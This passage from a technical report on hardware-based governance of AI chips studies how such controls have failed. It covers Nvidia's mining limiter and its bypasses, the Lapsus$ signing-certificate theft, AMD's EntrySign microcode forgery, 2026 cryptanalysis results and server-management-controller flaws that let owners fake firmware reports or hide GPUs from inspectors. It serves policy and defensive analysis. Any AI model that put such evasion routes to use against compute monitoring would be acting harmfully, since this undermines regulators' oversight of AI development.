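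The March failure came from Nvidia's own driver, not an attack. Nvidia gave driver 470.05 to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows preview programme with part of the limiter missing. HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase found that it no longer slowed mining, and Notebookcheck reported the hash rates in the table's first row along with Nvidia's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. An attestation report would also have correctly identified it as genuine. Nvidia withdrew the file, but copies were already in circulation, and the driver had no expiry date.

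Two things limited the damage. The driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and the checks for mining rigs still worked.

Nvidia's fix applied only to cards that it had not yet sold. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060 cards required driver 466.27 or later. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had blown fuses in the new chips so that they would reject older firmware and, as a result, older drivers. Driver 466.27 was newer than the leaked 470.05 despite its lower number, so a check that compared only the numbers would have let the leaked driver through. Cards from the first three months could still use the leaked driver, and Nvidia did not label the boxes to distinguish old cards from new.

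Nvidia also extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. It labelled these cards "Lite Hash Rate" because earlier cards of the same models had no limit. Wuebbling stated in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards already purchased would keep their full speed.

Less than three months after the new cards' release, an update to the mining program NBMiner partly bypassed their limiter. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported the gain on 15 August. TechRadar described the update as a workaround that applied to one algorithm and did not remove the restriction. T-Rex, another mining program, left the Ethereum limit in place and used the card's idle capacity to mine a second currency, which the limiter did not restrict.

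NiceHash never explained how it restored full speed, presumably to keep Nvidia from fixing the weakness, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. Tom's Hardware confirmed the result on its own card in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The card had previously reached 77 MH/s, which is 70 per cent of 110 MH/s, so it was probably already benefiting from a partial workaround.

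The evidence suggests that NiceHash did not break Nvidia's cryptography. Its program ran on Nvidia's own drivers, and according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, the later release for the newest cards required a recent one. About two weeks after the full unlock, Nvidia restored the limit with another driver, 512.95. Mui's *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter* reported a test in which an RTX 3060 fell to 25 MH/s, from 46 on the previous driver. A new driver would be unlikely to repair a broken signature check in the card itself.

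Owners could undo that repair by reinstalling the previous driver, 512.77. The 2021 cards had a minimum driver version, but Nvidia had set it at manufacture, and 512.77 was well above it. Rollback protection blocks a flawed release only if the manufacturer raises the minimum version after finding the flaw.

Nvidia removed the limit in driver 522.25, after Ethereum had stopped using mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported the change on 13 October 2022 and noted that the release notes did not mention it. PC Gamer tested the driver on an older version of the currency, and its article *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reported that mining speed rose by more than a third, but that mining at that speed was far from profitable.

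### What held, and whether it mattered

None of the successful bypasses is known to have involved a forged firmware signature, though NiceHash's secrecy leaves some doubt about the last two. In 2022 a developer advertised a tool that would remove the limit by modifying the VBIOS, but Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs* noted that it also needed modified drivers and was not yet available to download. Tom's Hardware later reported that a supposed unlocker released to miners was malware.

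The limiter also raised the cost of mining while it lasted. To do the work of 10,000 unrestricted cards, a miner needed 20,000 cards at half speed or about 14,300 at 70 per cent. By the time full speed returned, an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and would have taken nearly a year to pay for itself, and the end of Ethereum mining was already planned.

It is unclear whether the limiter moved any cards from miners to gamers. Kress acknowledged that Nvidia did not know what share of its gaming cards went to miners. If the limiter had pushed miners towards the CMP cards, CMP sales should have risen, but ForkLog reported that they fell from $266 million to $105 million in the third quarter of 2021. Several governments had banned mining, which may account for some of the fall. A regulator that could not count the chips held by prohibited users would also struggle to judge whether its rule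 was working.

### How far the precedent reaches

The weakness miners exploited most was the limiter's need to recognise a workload. A licence that stops the whole chip does not have to do this, which is why Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter. Owners would gain nothing by disguising the work or mixing it with something else. However, licensing would still be vulnerable to a mistake like the one in March. If a chip maker signed a single release without the licence check, owners could install it on every chip whose minimum version allowed it.

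The limiter is a worse sign for proposals that do classify workloads, such as the reports on the type of work that O'Gara and colleagues discuss. Nvidia's detector became less effective within months, even though Ethereum miners could not change their algorithm without the network rejecting their answers. AI developers can rewrite their training code as they like, so a detector would have to recognize workloads that could keep changing.

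Miners were also weaker opponents than those a treaty would have to consider. They were numerous and commercially motivated, and one group went beyond software, stealing data from Nvidia in 2022 and demanding that it remove the limiter. But Nvidia meant the limiter to make its cards less attractive to miners, not to withstand a government laboratory. The sums at stake were smaller too. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 made about $5 a day in profit, so the limit cost its owner roughly $2.50 a day, or about $9 million a year across 10,000 cards. The 10,000 AI chips in the earlier cost example were worth $300 million.

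In one respect, though, miners were more dangerous than a lone smuggler. For a mining-software company, N in the cost formula was the number of cards owned by everyone who downloaded its program. But because the downloads were public, Nvidia could see that its limiter had failed and release a new driver. A state that bypassed a licence check would have strong reason to keep the method secret.

### Copy protection under another name

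The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argued that hardware-enabled governance is conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), technology for preventing people from copying films and games. Both put a lock and the means of opening it in the hands of the person the lock is meant to restrain. Rohlf concluded that such a mechanism must be nearly perfect to have long-term value, because an adversary will find and use any flaw, and flaws are hard to patch when the adversary has the chip.

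Rohlf expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for mistakes, and to target the source code and the devices of the engineers who wrote it. Obscuring the code is not guaranteed to prevent this. Many protected environments inside chips are written in C, a programming language in which memory errors are common and can let an attacker run their own code. CNAS had cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's keys, as a similar technology that has mostly withstood attack. Rohlf accepted the example but argued that an adversary would invest far more in escaping an export control than anyone spends on unlocking a phone.

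Rohlf also argues that if some sufficiently powerful chips lack the mechanism, an adversary will use those instead. Nvidia left such a gap with the RTX 3090, which never had the limiter because its $1,500 price made it less popular with miners, and with every card sold before the limit applied to its model.

Chip controls differ from copy protection, the usual comparison, because AI chips can't be copied. When one person strips the protection from a film, everyone can have a perfect copy, so a single failure can be enough to defeat the system. If a rule is meant to keep 10,000 chips out of a clandestine project and 200 escape it, the rule has still mostly worked. Petrie's licensing proposal follows this reasoning. It prioritizes stopping attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, accepts that harder physical attacks remain possible, and presents the firmware version as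 a partial solution.

The mining limiter weakens that reply when the rule depends on firmware. Although nobody could copy an RTX 3060, driver 470.05 and NiceHash's program were easy to copy, and each worked on a whole range of cards. Rohlf, much like Petrie, distinguished a flaw shared by every chip from a unique key that an attacker must extract from each one.

Nvidia needed its limiter to last only until Ethereum mining ended, about 16 months after the labelled cards went on sale, but the cards were back to full mining speed after roughly 12 months. Export controls have no such end date. Unique keys would not have prevented the March failure, because every RTX 3060 then on sale trusted the same Nvidia signature.

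## Firmware signing keys: the Nvidia theft of 2022 and AMD's microcode flaw of 2025

Nvidia makes that signature with its signing key. Each chip holds the matching public key, or a hash of it, and runs any firmware whose signature passes the check. Anyone else who could produce valid signatures could write firmware with no licence check or usage meter, and it would run on every chip that trusts the key.

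Rollback protection would not stop a forger, who can give altered firmware a higher version number than any real release. In Petrie's offline-licensing design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, so a forger could replace that key with their own and issue licences freely. Petrie writes that an attacker could get such firmware by stealing the manufacturer's signing key, or by recruiting an employee to sign an altered version or add a backdoor.

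Attestation would survive the theft of a firmware key better than licensing would, because altered firmware has a different hash and would not match any reference measurement that Nvidia has published. This holds if the boot ROM, or another stage that the forger cannot change, takes the measurement, and if Nvidia signs its references with a different key. However, a mismatch matters only if someone checks for it. On a smuggled chip that reports to nobody, a licence check depends entirely on the firmware signature.

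### What Lapsus$ took from Nvidia

Lapsus$, a group that extorted companies by threatening to publish their files, stole data from Nvidia in 2022 and demanded an end to the mining limiter. It claimed to have a terabyte of data, including source code for GPU drivers. Nvidia acknowledged losing staff passwords and some "proprietary information" but did not confirm the amount, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022).

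By early March, Lapsus$ had published about 20 gigabytes, or 2 per cent of what it claimed to hold. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reported that the files included two certificates for signing Windows drivers and programs. A certificate ties a company's name to a public key. Malware with Nvidia signatures appeared within days, so the matching secret keys must have leaked too. The signed files included remote-access trojans and Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords.

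Both certificates had expired, and Windows normally rejects drivers signed with an expired certificate. But according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, Windows requires a trusted timestamp on such drivers only if the certificate dates from after 29 July 2015, and Nvidia's were older. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* later linked one version of a malicious driver to a leaked Nvidia certificate, which had been revoked by then. Sophos noted that a certificate loses its validity only after someone notices malware signed with it and alerts Microsoft.

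Windows checks these certificates, but the GPU does not rely on them when it starts its own firmware. The differences matter for governance.

| | Windows signing certificates | GPU firmware keys |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the signature | Windows, on any PC | The GPU, or a security chip on its board |
| What a thief could load | Malware with the operating system's privileges | Firmware without a licence check or meter |
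| Who can withdraw trust | Microsoft, through Windows | Nvidia, through a change to each chip |
| Published in 2022 | Two, both expired | None reported |

It is not publicly known whether Lapsus$ also took firmware keys, though Nvidia's phrase "proprietary information" is broad enough to include them. The group's demand that Nvidia remove the mining limiter suggests that it did not have them, since with the keys it could have removed the limiter itself by signing a modified VBIOS. The program NiceHash released that May to restore full mining speed also suggests this, because it ran on Nvidia's own drivers, and miners would have had an easy alternative if the firmware keys had been public. Neither point rules out a thief who kept the keys secret, as a government might.

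The source code may matter more in the long run, because it would help an attacker search for mistakes in the drivers and Nvidia cannot revoke it.

### How AMD's processors accepted forged microcode

Attackers can sometimes forge a signature without stealing the key. In September 2024 researchers at Google told AMD that they could make its processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed. They named the flaw EntrySign, and its main identifier is CVE-2024-56161. Microcode defines how a processor's instructions behave, so altering it can change what a program does without changing the program itself.

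Each AMD microcode update comes with a public key and a signature. The processor first hashes the public key to confirm that it belongs to AMD, and then checks the signature against a hash of the update's contents. Both steps are safe only if an attacker who knows a genuine input x cannot find a different input x′ for which

H(x′) = H(x),

where H is the hash function. For H, AMD used AES-CMAC, which is a message authentication code. Such a code lets people who share a secret key confirm that a message came from someone else who has it, and it offers no protection against a dishonest person with the key. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, reproduced Google's explanation on a security mailing list. A person with the key can follow the intermediate values of the calculation and choose data that cancels out a change, so that the altered input produces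 the original hash.

Every Zen processor needed the same CMAC key to run the check, so an attacker who extracted it from one chip would have it for all the others. The Google team mentioned an electron microscope and measurements of power use as possible ways to do this. The key in an old Zen 1 processor turned out to be an example key from a publication by NIST, the US standards institute, and AMD reused it until at least Zen 4. With that key, the team could create new public keys that had the same hash as AMD's, and altered microcode that shared a signature with a genuine update, without using AMD's secret signing key. According to *This Week in Security*, AMD signs microcode with 2048-bit RSA, a signature scheme that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The attack exploited the weak hash that RSA signed and did not require breaking RSA.

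In the cost formula, exploiting EntrySign had a one-time cost F and almost no cost per chip. Google published its EntrySign tools on 5 March 2025, which brought F close to zero for everyone else.

The Google team demonstrated the flaw on Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 to its bulletin on 7 April 2025, so the affected server processors range from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series. GCVE's *GHSA-FXG4-QP5Q-79P3* (2025), a database record of a companion flaw in the same check, also lists desktop and laptop processors and the Instinct MI300A, an AI accelerator that combines a GPU with Zen processor cores. The record describes a risk to the processor cores but does not mention the GPU's firmware.

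An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, outside any virtual machine. AMD scored EntrySign at 7.2 out of 10 and the companion flaw at 6.4, and the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that require such rights. An owner trying to evade a rule already has those rights, so the scores understate the danger to governance.

### Why the flaw undermined attestation

A customer who relies on AMD's SEV-SNP checks an attestation report before trusting a server that someone else operates. An operator who can load malicious microcode could change how the processor runs the customer's programs even if the processor is genuine and the report is correctly signed.

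Google demonstrated this with a test patch that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. Programs use these numbers to make encryption keys, so an attacker who can predict the numbers may be able to work out the keys. To keep the test harmless, the team also made the instruction mark its result as invalid, so that correctly written software would reject it.

The flaw could also affect checks on an H100, because Nvidia's verifier is meant to run inside the protected virtual machine. On an AMD server, an operator who loaded altered microcode might be able to change the verifier's result, even if the GPU's report was accurate.

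AMD's repair replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. The flawed check is in the processor's read-only memory, so AMD cannot correct it there. Instead, the separate security processor installs the new check early in start-up, before the main cores can load any microcode. This works only if the server has the new firmware.

A remote verifier can check whether the repair is in place because the attestation report contains security version numbers, and AMD has published the minimum for a repaired machine, hexadecimal 18 on Milan processors and 17 on Genoa. AMD derives the key that signs the report partly from these numbers, so a machine with older firmware cannot simply report a higher one. On Milan, the theft of the root seed described earlier defeats this protection, because the thief can derive the key for any version. For the older Naples and Rome processors, AMD lists a minimum microcode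 version but no value for a verifier to check, since they do not support SEV-SNP.

A verifier can refuse an unpatched machine but cannot repair it. If the owner never installs the update, the machine keeps working and accepting forged microcode, so a licensing rule written in microcode would remain open to the attack on that machine.

The fix also took a long time to reach users. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a confidential fix on 17 December. In January 2025 the motherboard maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a public download page. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, said in a message quoted by Solar Designer that other people were already discussing how to extract the fix. Someone who compares the code before and after a fix can often work out the flaw. Google and AMD disclosed the flaw on 3 February, 131 days after Google's report.

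Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), published 14 months after the disclosure, warned that operating system updates cannot fully fix the problem. The server or motherboard maker has to update the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor. Without that update, the processor cannot accept microcode in the new format. Updated versions of Linux give unpatched machines the last compatible microcode, from October 2025, so they miss later security fixes. An inspector who finds an unpatched server would have to check whether the maker ever released an update for that model before treating the missing patch as a sign of cheating.

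### Keeping a key safe, and withdrawing it

Companies can keep a signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without releasing the key. If the two Windows keys had existed only inside such devices, Lapsus$ could not have published them, but it might still have used the devices to sign files while inside Nvidia's network.

An HSM also signs whatever an authorised person submits, so it would not have stopped Nvidia from mistakenly signing driver 470.05 without the full mining limiter.

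A manufacturer can reduce the risk from one dishonest or careless person by splitting the key so that, for example, any two of three holders must cooperate to sign. Suppose that each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing their share to a thief while the chips are in use, and that the losses are independent. The chance that the thief gets at least two shares is

3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³ ≈ 0.7 per cent,

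compared with 5 per cent for a key with a single holder. If all three holders work in the same building and use the same network, the losses are not independent and the benefit shrinks. With a suitable method the shares produce an ordinary signature, so chips already sold would accept it.

Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, and a treaty could apply the same idea to firmware. If the United States and China each held a necessary share of a signing key, neither could secretly authorise firmware that removed the rule. But either could also block an urgent security patch. Each holder would have to examine the code before signing, so Nvidia would have to show a foreign government source code that it now keeps from nearly everyone.

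If a key leaks anyway, the manufacturer can try to revoke it. A chip can store hashes of several public keys and have a fuse for each one. Blowing a fuse permanently disables its key, and the chip then accepts only firmware signed with one of the others. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation among the functions of the external security chip. The quoted passage does not give the number of spare keys or what triggers a switch to one of them.

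Revocation protects chips still in the factory and chips whose owners cooperate. An owner who wants to run forged firmware will not install the update that blows the fuse. Microsoft can distribute a list of revoked certificates to Windows computers, but Nvidia has no equivalent way to reach a GPU in a disconnected data centre.

If a chip's boot ROM accepts only one public key, the manufacturer cannot revoke that key without disabling the chip. AMD could repair EntrySign because the security processor, which starts before the main cores, has its own signature check. AMD could not have repaired a similar flaw in the first signature check, because nothing runs earlier that could apply a fix.

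### What the cryptographic results of 2026 change

HSMs and split keys protect the secret key from theft, but not from an attacker who can calculate it from the public key, which anyone with a chip or a firmware file can usually obtain. Signature schemes rely on that calculation taking too much computing power to be practical.

For RSA, the attacker has to factor a large number n into two primes. With the best general method known to the public, the number field sieve, the work grows roughly as

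exp[(64/9)^(1/3) · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3)].

On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from a public list of challenges. Factoring a 1024-bit number would take an estimated 30 times as much work, and Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that have large numbers of data-centre GPUs. Factoring a 2048-bit number would take an estimated 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, so the result poses no comparable threat to the 2048-bit key that signs AMD's microcode.

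The formula assumes that nobody finds a better method, and AI systems are now searching for one. In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in older 1024-bit RSA. One lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. A firmware attacker has less need for bulk factoring, because a manufacturer can use a single signing key for a whole product line.

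Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

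Outsiders have used an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December to try to work out which algorithms are affected. In it, the NSA asked operators of national security systems to list the algorithms they use and look particularly for certain kinds, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Elliptic-curve signatures rely on a different mathematical problem from factoring, and the number in a curve's name is its size in bits. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and P-384 might serve as a stopgap.

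Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, added that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not show that it is insecure. But Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, relayed security expert Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. The report is second-hand, but a manufacturer choosing a key it can never replace already has good reason to avoid P-256. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

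The schemes that protect AI chips are only partly public. Nvidia's H100 brief mentions code authentication without naming an algorithm. In Nvidia's open-source driver, the message that passes the GSP's loader to the FSP has room for a 3072-bit public key and signature, which is consistent with RSA-3072. The processor makers publish the formats of their attestation reports.

| What the signature protects | Scheme | Position in December 2026 |
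|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode | RSA-2048 | No known break, but shorter than the NSA's earlier minimum |
| H100 firmware loader | Probably RSA-3072 | Meets the earlier minimum |
| H100 and AMD SEV-SNP attestation reports | P-384 | Usable as a stopgap, according to Valsorda |
| Intel TDX attestation reports | P-256 | Under suspicion |

None of these schemes is post-quantum. A manufacturer can update the later stages of a chip's firmware to add post-quantum checks, but the boot ROM will still use the old scheme. An attacker who could forge the old signature could replace the first updatable stage and remove the new checks. For an H100 already in use, the chain is therefore no stronger than the scheme Nvidia chose before making the chip.

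The NSA has the same concern about other equipment, and has warned that some of what is bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). This may give chip makers a commercial reason to change their boot ROMs, at least for products they sell to the government. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists eight companies that support a faster move, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design their own AI chips. Nvidia and AMD are not on the list, but most of the eight are cloud and internet companies, so their absence is weak evidence about either chip maker's plans.

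A designer who puts a post-quantum scheme in a boot ROM today also has to guess which scheme will stay secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. In the week of the NSA advisory, Anthropic published a result on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main signature standard. The company reported no practical break, but Otto quoted it as saying it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Valsorda considers the result entirely theoretical and still recommends ML-DSA.

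One cautious choice is to require two signatures, an old one and a post-quantum one, so that a forger must break both. Another is to use LMS or XMSS, which the NSA approves only for signing firmware and software. Their security depends on a hash function rather than newer mathematics. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and signing twice with the same key can let an attacker forge signatures. A manufacturer that restores an HSM from an old backup, or signs at several sites, therefore has to track exactly which keys it has used. It also has to choose the hash function well, because a scheme built on AMD's CMAC with the published key would be open to forgery, as AMD's microcode signing was in EntrySign.

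## Flaws in server management controllers

Even a perfect signature scheme for GPU firmware would not protect the other computers in the same server. The most powerful of these is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administers the server even when the server is off. Someone who controls the BMC can change the server from below the operating system, where a monitoring program would probably miss the change.

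### What the controller can reach

A single login to a server's management controller lets an administrator switch the server on or off, use its keyboard and screen remotely, start it from a different disk image and update its firmware. Moore (2026) pointed out in *Lights Out*, an August talk at the Black Hat security conference, that the controller starts before any of the server's own firmware and that only cutting the mains power stops it. Security software runs in the main operating system and, according to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026), can detect little of what happens in the layer beneath it.

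In Nvidia's AI servers, the board that carries the GPUs has its own controller, the HGX Management Controller (HMC), which passes health readings and firmware updates between the GPUs and the server's main controller without involving the operating system. Nvidia did not intend an administrator of the main controller to control the HMC automatically, but two flaws allowed it. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned of the first, CVE-2024-0114, which affects eight-GPU boards of the H100's generation and has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) records a similar flaw in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Nvidia's notice of 16 September 2025, as listed in Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025), scored it at 6.7.

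The owner may not need a password for the main controller. On servers that use OpenBMC, open-source controller software that several manufacturers build on, Moore found that anyone with full rights on the operating system can create a controller account over an internal connection. Companies that rent out whole servers turn this connection off because a customer could otherwise take over the controller. The firmware security company Eclypsium showed in 2019 that malicious controller firmware on a rented server could survive into the next customer's rental, according to its *A Historic First*.

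### AMI's login bypass

Many server makers buy MegaRAC, controller software made by American Megatrends (AMI). In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC that let an attacker on the network become an administrator without a password. MegaRAC can skip the login check for requests that come over the server's own internal connection, but it identified those requests by a field that any sender could fill in.

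Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* scored the flaw at 10.0 for controllers reachable from the internet and 9.6 for those reachable only from a neighbouring network. The company confirmed the flaw in the HPE Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing, and in the Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U. It concluded from the code alone that an ASRock Rack device was also affected. A search found about 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers on the public internet.

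On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first management controller flaw in the catalogue. Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix the flaw or stop using the affected product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. The listing is good evidence of real attacks, but it does not show that any reached an AI cluster.

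Eclypsium found the flaw while examining AMI's fix for a similar login bypass from 2023. The company could not tell whether that fix had been incomplete or a later change had introduced the new flaw.

### Three repairs for one Supermicro flaw

The AMI flaw gave intruders the powers an owner already has. A flaw in Supermicro's controllers let owners choose which firmware a controller runs, a decision the company had meant to keep for itself.

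Supermicro's controllers are supposed to install only firmware that the company has signed. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), an analysis by Binarly, explains why the signature check failed. The signature covers certain parts of the firmware file, and the controller located those parts using a table inside the same file. An attacker who altered the table could have the controller verify a genuine copy of the signed parts and then install something else, without breaking the signature scheme, which was usually RSA-4096. Nvidia's security researchers found the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025.

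Binarly bypassed that repair, and the bypass is tracked as CVE-2025-7937. Binarly also found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in products that use a different kind of table. The Hacker News (2025) reported severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 when the two flaws became public in September 2025.

The second flaw also defeated the hardware root of trust on Supermicro's X13SEM-F motherboard. At start-up, this feature checked the bootloader, the first software the controller loads, but not the operating system kernel that the bootloader starts. Binarly's altered kernel therefore ran normally. A root of trust protects only the stages that the start-up chain checks, and buyers cannot learn from a product description how many stages are checked.

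Supermicro's next repairs failed as well. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly bypassed them in both product lines, partly because one update had removed the first repair's checks. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026* (2026) scores the resulting flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, at 7.2 each. Supermicro released a third round of repairs in January 2026, which Ivanov judged to work.

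He still had two reservations. Supermicro had not changed its signing key, so the old, vulnerable releases still have valid signatures, and the controller rejects them only because the new version expects a different file layout. On the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the controller's ordinary operating system, whereas the old ones ran in a protected environment, so someone with full rights on the controller might be able to skip the new checks.

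### From the controller into the server

In 2023, Nvidia's offensive-security team presented a study of what an attacker can do after taking over a controller. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the team reverse-engineered AMI firmware, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. One exploit let the team run its own code on the controller without logging in. The firmware lacked basic protections against memory errors that modern operating systems have by default, and it stored encrypted passwords beside the keys that decrypt them.

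The team then moved from the controller to the main server, using the remote console to get a command line on the server's operating system without an account there. It also found that the controller could write directly to the chip that stores the server's start-up settings, and used this to turn off secure boot on a real system. AMI patched the flaws, and Nvidia issued its own CVE numbers in parallel so that its customers could act sooner.

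Some controllers can also read and write the server's memory while it runs. Moore cites 2019 research in which the controllers on HPE and Dell servers did this without any software on the server and without any sign that the operating system could detect. He found this harder on Supermicro boards, because the attacker first has to change the controller's settings and restart the server, and the server's IOMMU can block the access.

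Flaws in AI infrastructure have continued to appear in 2026. The internal attack team of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, reported a Supermicro flaw that could let an administrator take over the controller permanently. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-3820* (2026) dates the flaw to 4 June and gives it a severity score of 7.2. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* announced corrected firmware that the company was still testing, and listed 23 motherboards under the number of a different flaw, CVE-2025-12006. In July, Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) reported another Supermicro flaw, CVE-2026-3821, with a score of 8.8. Moore also found flaws in the login exchange of OpenBMC-based systems, and TechSpot lists Nvidia among the makers affected.

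### Which flaws matter to a regulator

As with EntrySign, severity scores are a poor guide for a regulator, who needs to know what each flaw adds to the rights an owner already has. Ranking the flaws this way gives a different order from ranking them by severity score.

| Flaw | Score | What the attacker needs first | What an owner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-54085, AMI | 10.0 | Network access | Nothing; the owner can already log in |
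| CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, Supermicro | 6.6 and 6.4 | Administrator rights | Altered firmware on the controller |
| CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, Supermicro | 7.2 each | Administrator rights | The same, after the repair |
| CVE-2024-0114, Nvidia Hopper boards | 8.1 | Administrator rights on the main controller | Control of the GPU board's controller |
| CVE-2025-23337, Nvidia GB200, GB300 and B300 | 6.7 | Administrator rights on the main controller | Control of the GPU board's controller |
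| CVE-2026-3820, Supermicro | 7.2 | Administrator rights | Possible permanent control of the controller |

The flaw with the highest severity score is useless to a cheating owner, but the one with the lowest can be used to bypass a check that Supermicro built to stop anyone, including the owner, from changing its firmware.

Whether altered controller firmware helps the owner depends on where the governance mechanism gets its information. If inspectors query the management controller to learn how many GPUs a server holds, which firmware it runs and how much power it draws, they rely entirely on a computer that belongs to the party under inspection. Moore describes iLOBleed, malicious firmware that researchers found on HPE controllers in 2021, which faked its own upgrade and stayed in place while the controller reported a new version. An owner could use the same technique to hide GPUs or to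 report a patch that was never installed.

Someone who takes over the controller could also interfere with a monitoring agent on the server's operating system, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, by restarting the server with a different operating system or, on some models, changing the agent's memory. But the owner can stop the agent without the flaw, so the flaw adds little unless the agent is protected from the owner's operating system.

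If an agent stops reporting or gives false readings on a server with CVE-2024-54085, the owner can tell inspectors that an outside hacker was responsible, and the CISA listing makes this excuse plausible. A rule could remove the excuse by holding owners responsible for unpatched controllers, but it would also punish some real victims of hacking.

The controller can also send the GPU old firmware, which the GPU will install unless its rollback protection blocks it. Old firmware is also a problem elsewhere in the server. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) warned that someone with physical access could restore firmware from before a 2024 patch, reopening a flaw in AMD's security processor. AMD is adding protections, even though it does not design SEV-SNP to withstand physical attacks.

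A compromised controller should matter much less where the GPU checks its own firmware at start-up and signs its own reports. The controller then only carries messages, so it can delay a report, block it or cut the power, but it cannot forge one without the GPU's attestation key. If the regulator treats a missing report as a failed one, a compromised controller can do little to undermine oversight. This holds only if the regulator's own computer checks the report and enforces a minimum firmware version.

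### How long patches take

A fix for a management controller passes through several companies before it reaches a server. AMI released its fix for CVE-2024-54085 on 11 March 2025, and each server maker then had to adapt it to its own products. According to Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025), HPE took nine days and Lenovo 37. Operators then had to schedule downtime, which is expensive for a cluster partway through a weeks-long training run. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities 106 days after AMI released the fix.

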